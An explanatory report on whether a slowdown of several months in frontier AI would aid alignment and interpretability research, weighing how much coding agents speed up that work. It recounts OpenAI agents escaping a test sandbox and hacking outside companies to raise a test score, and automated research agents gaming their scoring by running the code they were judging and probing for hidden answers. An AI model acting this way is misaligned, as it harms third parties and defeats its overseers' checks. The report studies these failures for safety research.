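# Would a slowdown of several months in frontier AI matter for alignment and interpretability research now that coding agents speed it up?

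## What a slowdown of several months means and why its value is disputed

Frontier models are the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of these companies publicly warned that the models might soon improve faster than anyone could learn to understand or control them. By September, several of the companies' leaders were calling for a slowdown.

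In a slowdown of several months, a model that would appear in March 2027 at the present pace might appear between June and September instead, and every later model would also arrive three to six months late. Researchers would have more time to study the weaker models before each new one arrived, but it is unclear whether AI safety research would be materially further along as a result. AI agents now write and run much of the code in that research, so a month of work no longer produces a fixed amount of progress. People who agree about the dangers of AI draw opposite conclusions from this.

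### Alignment, interpretability and coding agents

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. A misaligned system has goals or behaviors that its developers did not intend. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that misalignment may stay hidden until the system gets more autonomy or becomes more capable.

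Much of the daily work in alignment research is routine. Suppose a company's model sometimes reports that it has fixed a software bug when it has not. A researcher might write three hundred programming tasks, some of them impossible, and count how often the model reports failure. The researcher then changes the training, perhaps by rewarding honest reports of failure, and counts again on new tasks, because the model may only have learned to recognise the old ones.

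Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a model by studying its internal activity as well as its outputs. A model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no programmer wrote down what any of them means. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared the goal to a very precise MRI scan of a model. In the example of the false bug reports, an interpretability researcher would record the model's internal activity while it writes true and false reports, look for a pattern that accompanies the false ones, and suppress that pattern to see whether the false reports stop. If they do, the pattern might help flag false reports that nobody can check directly. Here, "safety research" means alignment and interpretability research together.

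A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human help. Both examples above consist largely of code. The researcher can describe the experiment in a paragraph, and the agent writes the program, fixes it when it crashes and returns a table of results. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That figure doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, and most of that code has nothing to do with safety.

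*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the basic case for wanting more time. It argues that in some realistic scenarios, AI kills or disempowers all of humanity unless restraint gives alignment research more time. On this reasoning, the value of a delay is the additional research it allows before frontier models reach the danger level, which is the level of capability at which a misaligned model could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Nobody knows exactly where that level lies.

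### Pauses, slower progress and waiting periods

An explicit slowdown is a deliberate, announced reduction in how fast frontier models become more capable. One company can slow down alone, several can agree to do so, or a law can require it. The current term is "pacing", and Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what it means. People use such terms for at least three different things, each of which produces a delay of months in a different way.

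In a pause, frontier capabilities stop improving for a time. A six-month pause delays every later model by about six months, or by less if the companies use the time to collect chips and ideas and then catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a pause in an August 2026 letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder, because AI progress would later resume from a worse position.

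Companies can also keep improving their models more slowly. A year at half speed produces six months of progress, so it causes the same delay as a six-month pause, but researchers get somewhat better models to study and work with in the meantime. Leicht describes how governments or companies could slow development by capping the computing power used for it, requiring developers to meet a safety standard before they continue, or limiting how much models improve within a given period.

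A slowdown here usually means slowing a future, faster pace of progress rather than today's. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the present one. Ball and others expect AI systems to take over more and more of the work of designing and training their successors (recursive self-improvement), and they want to restrain the resulting acceleration. Samuel Hammond, another commentator in the same post, expects that under full automation, a step in capability that recently took three to six months would take a day or less. He would like to put artificial buffers between such steps to replace the human delays that automation would remove. If Hammond is right, a three-month delay at that point would hold off about ninety steps of that size, compared with one at most at the pace of early 2026.

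A waiting period restricts only what a company may do with a model it has already trained. For a fixed time, nobody may use the new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) observe in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that capability research meanwhile continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) Published estimates of the delay from waits of 14 to 90 days range from about two weeks to about five months.

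### The calls for a slowdown, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early proposal for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During those months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and research was to shift to making existing systems more interpretable, robust and aligned. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No such pause followed. Amodei has since written that the idea made little sense at the time, because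 the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

The idea of a pause returned in 2026, this time from inside the companies. According to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing on 4 June. Sceptics suspected a business strategy, and Scientific American noted that the call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

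A week later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They add that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. Their only request is for Washington to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions that pacing automated AI development would require.

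The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they did not name a length of delay, an event that should trigger one, or a mechanism. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, written the day after publication, thezvi counts this as a strength, because people who thought a slowdown premature could still sign a request to prepare for one. The statement eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the signatories had softened their message and should have mentioned an option to stop. Support was broad, but a signature is weak evidence that the signer wanted a slowdown in July 2026, let alone one of a particular length. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network,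 who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

The leaders went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models, though not to halt training. His plan begins with giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with one another, before an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Berkowitz presents Musk as a newcomer to such calls, overlooking the one he signed in 2023, and doubts whether the four men agree on what "slow" means.

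Critics objected the same day. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who argued that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing themselves without waiting for the government. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

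On 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself would try a wait of 14 days. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks.

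### The competing answers

Some people think coding agents have made each month of delay more valuable. Nick, a commenter quoted by thezvi, used to find slowing down as pointless as slightly delaying a roller coaster, and still believes a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. But after seeing how much agents had sped up the best interpretability and alignment researchers Nick knew, Nick now thinks six more months "might decide how this goes".

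The same speed-up can also support the opposite conclusion. If agents do in a week what used to take a team months, safety research might keep up without a slowdown. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on one open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. This result fits that view, although Noahpinion presents it as evidence about automation, not as an argument against slowing down. But agents speed up capability research too, so safety research keeps up only if it gains at least as much from them.

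Others hold that a few months are too short to matter. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), who signed the 2023 letter, likens Anthropic's offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85, and he wants the car to stop. Amodei's own hope in September depended on "an extra year or two", and Gould and Bostock calculate that the November proposals would gain less time than that.

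Another worry is that a slowdown holds back the tools that safety researchers need. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an outsider's account of the company's strategy, describes a plan to race to roughly human-level AI that can then help with alignment research. If safety depends on that help, delaying the model also delays the help. How far the worry applies depends on the kind of slowdown. A pause keeps the next model from everyone. Amodei's waiting period bars only research aimed at making future models more capable, so a company could give the new model to its safety researchers on the first day.

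## How much faster coding agents make research

The value of an extra month depends partly on how much research fits into it. A speed-up is how many times faster people work with AI tools than without them, and estimates for coding agents and earlier AI coding tools range from slightly below one to about twelve. Much of that range comes from measuring different things, such as how quickly a programmer finishes a task, how much code a company produces or how productive its employees feel. Each of these can improve without research speeding up by the same amount.

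### METR's trials with programmers

The most careful experiment is badly out of date. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, most of them a couple of hours long. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, so that they couldn't keep it for the tasks it suited best. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

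These people knew their projects so well that an early-2025 assistant could add little, and they threw away more than half of what it wrote. Similarly, code that agents wrote on their own often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

By that autumn METR was running a longer replication, which it mentions in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). The first results came out in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though the margins of error for both groups included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI and withheld the tasks where they would miss it most. Experiments that require people to work without AI get harder to run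 as it improves, and METR has been looking at substitutes, such as the automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts listed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

The 19% slowdown doesn't apply to the agents of late 2026. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because several of the newer figures are based on employees' estimates of how fast they work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have counted

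In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude now writes over 80% of that code, up from a few percent before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines, regardless of their quality.

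Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would not have had an engineer work on them for that long, so the fixes are useful but shouldn't be counted as four years of saved research.

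Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a job without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. Another copy of Claude judges success by reading the session, so the 76% can include work that later turned out to be wrong.

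In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would have with no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) was more critical of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, objecting to its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. By October, staff put their speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times on average in informal polls on the company's chat system, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). They voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

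In September, OpenAI calculated in *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of its two reports on the subject, that its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. The ratio measures effort, so an agent that spends a night on a failed approach still adds more than a workday to the agents' total. Spending on agents has the same defect as a measure, and it has grown even faster. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 by the time of OpenAI's second report in November, while the heaviest users reached $23,000.

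The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", is more useful because it deals with results. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't show that agents now do half of the research, as a headline like The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) could suggest. This selection can bias the figure upward, because people avoid delegating tasks they expect agents to fail, or downward, because people delegate harder tasks as agents improve.

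Coding agents still often need human help with longer tasks. In OpenAI's data for the first half of the year, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR's best-known measurement does not depend on any company's choice of tasks. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a fixed collection, has an agent attempt them all, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the agent's time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, and a doubling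 time of about 3.6 months.

An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people 27 hours, so it can't be trusted with a task of that length. The 27 hours is how long people take, not how long the agent works. The human times are also uncertain for long tasks, because it is expensive to have people do them. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, which is a larger problem here because a lot of research has none.

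METR also tested models on some tasks that are hard to score. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so these failures may not last. But designing evaluations is everyday work in alignment research, and this evidence suggests that agents in November 2026 were far better at building evaluations than at thinking of ones worth building.

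### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

If coding took up 40% of a researcher's time before agents arrived, and agents make it five times faster, then the 40 hours of coding in a 100-hour project now take 8. The other 60 hours don't change, so the project takes 68 hours and the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast.

In general, if p is the share of time that people used to spend on the accelerated work and k is the speed-up of that work,

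total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to its own organisation. If k becomes so large that code appears instantly, the term p/k vanishes and the project still takes 60 hours. The speed-up can then never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Making the agents better at coding hardly helps beyond a certain point, while extending them to other parts of the work helps a lot:

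| Share of time accelerated (p) | Twice as fast | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |

The share p is the share of research time spent on coding before the speed-up. In the example, coding now takes 8 hours out of 68, or 12%. Someone who surveyed researchers today and put 12% into the formula would wrongly conclude that coding agents hardly matter.

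We can also use the formula to check the self-reports. For the median respondent at Anthropic to produce four times as much on the same projects, agents must have sped up tasks that took at least 75% of the old working time, even if they did those tasks instantly. A twelvefold gain would require at least 92%. Some people's work may be like that, but it seems more likely that many of those who voted were thinking of the tasks they give to agents and forgot the meetings, the waiting and the dead ends.

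The value of k depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 46%, the average time is 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours, which makes k about 1.5. At OpenAI's 79% success rate for monitoring training runs, k would be about 3.1, and at its 25% for model-serving code, only 1.2. This calculation treats failed attempts as useless, but they often leave something usable or need only a hint, so k could be higher. It also assumes that the researcher notices every failure within those 20 minutes, and k would be lower if they didn't.

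Amdahl's law treats the mix of work as fixed, but researchers change it. According to Brinsa, a researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to leave some ideas untested because the programming would have taken a day or two, and that they now try far more of them. The formula omits the gain from testing these extra ideas. The size of that gain depends on how good the ideas are, and researchers presumably tried the best ones first.

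### The steps that stay slow

A researcher can now set up some experiments in an afternoon but may still have to wait for a training run. If setup used to take one day and the run takes two, making setup five times faster cuts the total from 3 days to 2.2. Researchers can and do work on other projects while they wait; OpenAI researchers increasingly run four or more agents at once. That helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last one, which is common in research into why a model behaves as it does.

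Agents can cut some of the time spent waiting for training runs. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training speeds up far less. An agent that watches a run overnight and restarts it after a crash also saves a morning. But when the code is already efficient, the speed of the chips still limits how quickly a large model can be trained.

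The supply of chips also limits how much coding agents can speed up research. OpenAI calls computing power "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. The number of experiments per person at the company reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the record may not be due to coding agents alone. If agents let researchers prepare five times as many experiments as before but the cluster can run only twice as many, most of the experiments will have to wait or be dropped.

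People have kept most of their advantage over agents in deciding what to do. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what agents at OpenAI write. Anthropic tested this ability using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the human's. It preferred the model's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

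Anthropic had picked these moments because the human did poorly, so the result doesn't show superhuman judgement. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the human had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A model that often catches a researcher's poor choices is useful and saves time that a count of merged code wouldn't measure, but on these results researchers couldn't leave it to run the project.

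Checking may even get slower. In the example with 100 hours of work, 10 additional hours of checking would reduce the total speed-up from 1.5 to 1.3. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code to read. It now has Claude read every proposed change first, and an analysis of past incidents on its public website suggested that this would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to have the answer clarified, checked or revised. They did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise.

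Research results are also harder to check than code. A crash makes it obvious that a program is broken, but a program that measures the wrong thing can run without errors and produce normal-looking results. A researcher who gets more results from coding agents each day has less time to check each one.

### How much faster the models themselves improve

Another approach is to ask whether a company that uses agents everywhere gets better models sooner, rather than studying individual steps. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published the results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design in detail. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. They interviewed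 about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is an index combining many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, as Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That might mean Anthropic's measured progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the later speedup.

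Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR for much of the case. Anthropic's own documents offer some support. Its public August risk report put the acceleration from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, which METR was allowed to read, the central estimate was just below twofold, according to Brinsa, although Anthropic suspected that this was too high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

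AI accounts for only part of the doubling. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has modelled the question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz was not surprised and thinks others should have expected it.

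Lifland and colleagues stress that progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger matter than employees 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt's model shows why. In it, progress in AI software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45,

where labour includes the work of people and of AI. With the computing power held constant, it takes about 2.6 times the labour to make progress 1.7 times as fast. Four times the labour, the median self-estimate at Anthropic in March, gives about 2.1 times the progress. So the survey and METR's result are less far apart than they look, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

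By the same equation, ten times more computing power for experiments would on its own make progress roughly 2.8 times as fast, and a hundred times more labour would make it about 12.6 times as fast. Speeding up only coding a hundredfold would help far less, because people still do the rest of the work. If coding made up 40% of the labour, the speed-up would be equivalent to 1.66 times the labour by Amdahl's law, which the equation converts to only 1.3 times the progress. The equation is more reliable for a doubling than for a hundredfold increase, because it has no ceiling and would allow any amount of progress on a single chip, given enough researchers.

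*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's equation to dispute METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from what it spends on training its finished models. Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if only labour increases, but twice the labour is enough if computing power for experiments also doubles. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half, which would put the speed-up due to AI at about 1.4 or less instead of 1.7. AI may have indirectly caused more of the acceleration if Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made them worth buying, but a team that gets the agents without the chips wouldn't get the speed-up that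 comes from the extra computing power.

### What this implies for safety researchers

These figures all cover AI research in general, or research that makes models more capable. Anthropic's poll covered people from across its research teams, and OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. We can still use the general figures to estimate a plausible speedup for alignment and interpretability, as long as we account for how that work differs.

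Suppose the study of false bug reports from the previous section used to take ten days: five to write the programming tasks and the code that runs them, one to run everything, two to read the model's answers, and two to decide what to test and what the outcome means. If agents make only the first part five times faster, the study takes six days, a speed-up of about 1.7. If they also halve the reading time, it takes five days, a speed-up of 2. If the one-day run is instead five days of retraining a large model, the original study takes fourteen days. Speeding up only the coding then reduces it to ten, a speed-up of just 1.4.

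Coding agents probably speed up safety research more than capability research in one respect, because many safety experiments use small models and short runs, so less of the time goes into waiting for chips. They probably help safety research less when it comes to judging results. A capability researcher can often see from a benchmark score whether a change worked, but METR found agents weak on questions like whether a model has become honest or has only learned to look honest to its testers. If coding made up between 40% and 70% of the work and agents make coding five times faster, safety research as a whole goes 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast. These shares are assumptions, and the speedup would be smaller for someone who mostly writes theory. It could be larger if agents carry out whole alignment experiments by themselves, at least on problems with a score to optimise.

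People in the field tend to report larger speedups, and Nick, the commenter from the previous section, may well be right about the best researchers. But programmers have misjudged even whether coding agents sped them up or slowed them down, and Anthropic's staff felt 12 times faster when the company's models were improving about twice as fast.

The speed-up also depends on how much computing power safety teams get. If Greenblatt's equation holds for them too, a team whose labour grows fourfold while its chips stay the same makes progress 2.1 times as fast. If it also loses half its chips, it makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

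## How far AI agents can carry out alignment research themselves

Amdahl's law limits the speed-up only while people still do part of the work. If agents could do whole projects, a safety team could run as many at once as its computing power allowed. In 2026, Anthropic published two large experiments with automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose and run alignment experiments and evaluate the results themselves. In both, the agents outscored human researchers at low cost. However, both used problems where a computer could score every attempt, which isn't true of much alignment research.

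### The research loop

Before an agent can work on the model that falsely reports fixing bugs, a person has to choose a way to measure the problem, such as the share of impossible programming tasks on which the model admits failure. The agent then reads earlier work, proposes a change to the training, writes the code and trains a copy of the model. A separate program tests the copy and returns a score. The agent compares the score with earlier ones, decides what to try next and starts again. Several agents can do this in parallel and read one another's results.

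After perhaps a hundred attempts, the researchers take the method with the best score and test it on tasks the agents never saw. Without this step, the score would be weak evidence that the method works. If 150 methods had no effect and chance typically moved each measured score by two percentage points, the best of them would still seem to improve the model by about five points. An agent may also have raised the score merely by teaching the model to recognise the original test tasks.

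### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

The figures mentioned earlier, 97% for Anthropic's models and 23% for two human researchers, come from an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The experiment deals with how a supervisor who makes mistakes can train a model that could outperform the supervisor, a problem people will face if models become more capable than they are.

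In the experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stands in for the human, and one with four billion stands in for the more capable AI. The small model judges which of two chatbot replies is better, and it is often wrong. The large model learns from these judgements. Ideally it picks up what the small model was trying to teach and ignores the mistakes. The score is

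performance gap recovered = (large model's accuracy − small model's accuracy) / (large model's accuracy if trained on correct answers − small model's accuracy).

If the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one would reach 80% with correct answers, a method that gets the large one to 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. In the example above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, including computing power. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in its later experiment, the same money would pay for 120 hours of work, with nothing left for computing power.

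The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Some of the agents' new methods worked well, including several in directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.93, searched inside the large model for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones, without using labels for which were which. It then gave more weight to the training examples where this pattern agreed with the small model's judgement.

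Anthropic acknowledges that people chose the problem and the scoring. They also gave each agent a different starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Agents also did worse when told which steps to follow.

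The best method carried over fairly well to other subjects, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model, and got an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method badly. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report describes one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested at that scale. The researchers also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were found on.

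The agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the large model choose it without using the small one. In programming, agents simply ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some extracted the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries.

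### Ten known failures

The second experiment is closer to how a company prepares a model for release. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. The ten include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and complying with harmful requests disguised to get past the model's training.

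For each failure, the agents had to improve the model's results on three to five public benchmarks at once. The score for a benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new training closes. A model that goes from being honest in 40% of cases to 85% has closed 45 of 60 points, or 75%. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third scores zero, while an ordinary average would give 60%. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded.

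Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method got half an hour of training on one chip. The agents had to describe each method in a short paper before they knew its result, so that they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. They never saw the test questions and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate copy of Claude read their code to enforce the rules.

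According to Anthropic, the agents improved all ten behaviours and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring methods also helped on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and found improvements in almost every case. The gains persisted when they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, but these were still fairly small, since the original models had at most seven billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in a model with 72 billion parameters.

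The 28 human researchers had an average of two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to work out an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' methods. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result, and Anthropic reports that Claude's best method was 20% ahead of it.

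The humans also never learned how their ideas scored, so they couldn't improve them, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea raised the score without harming the model's abilities, though a second try might have fixed that. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and it doesn't show that the agents have better ideas than experienced researchers. The agents can test many more ideas, at about $4 an hour in model usage.

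More surprisingly, agents that started from a human's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But all the agents had first read the research literature, so even those that chose their own idea had human ideas to draw on. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a single trial run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

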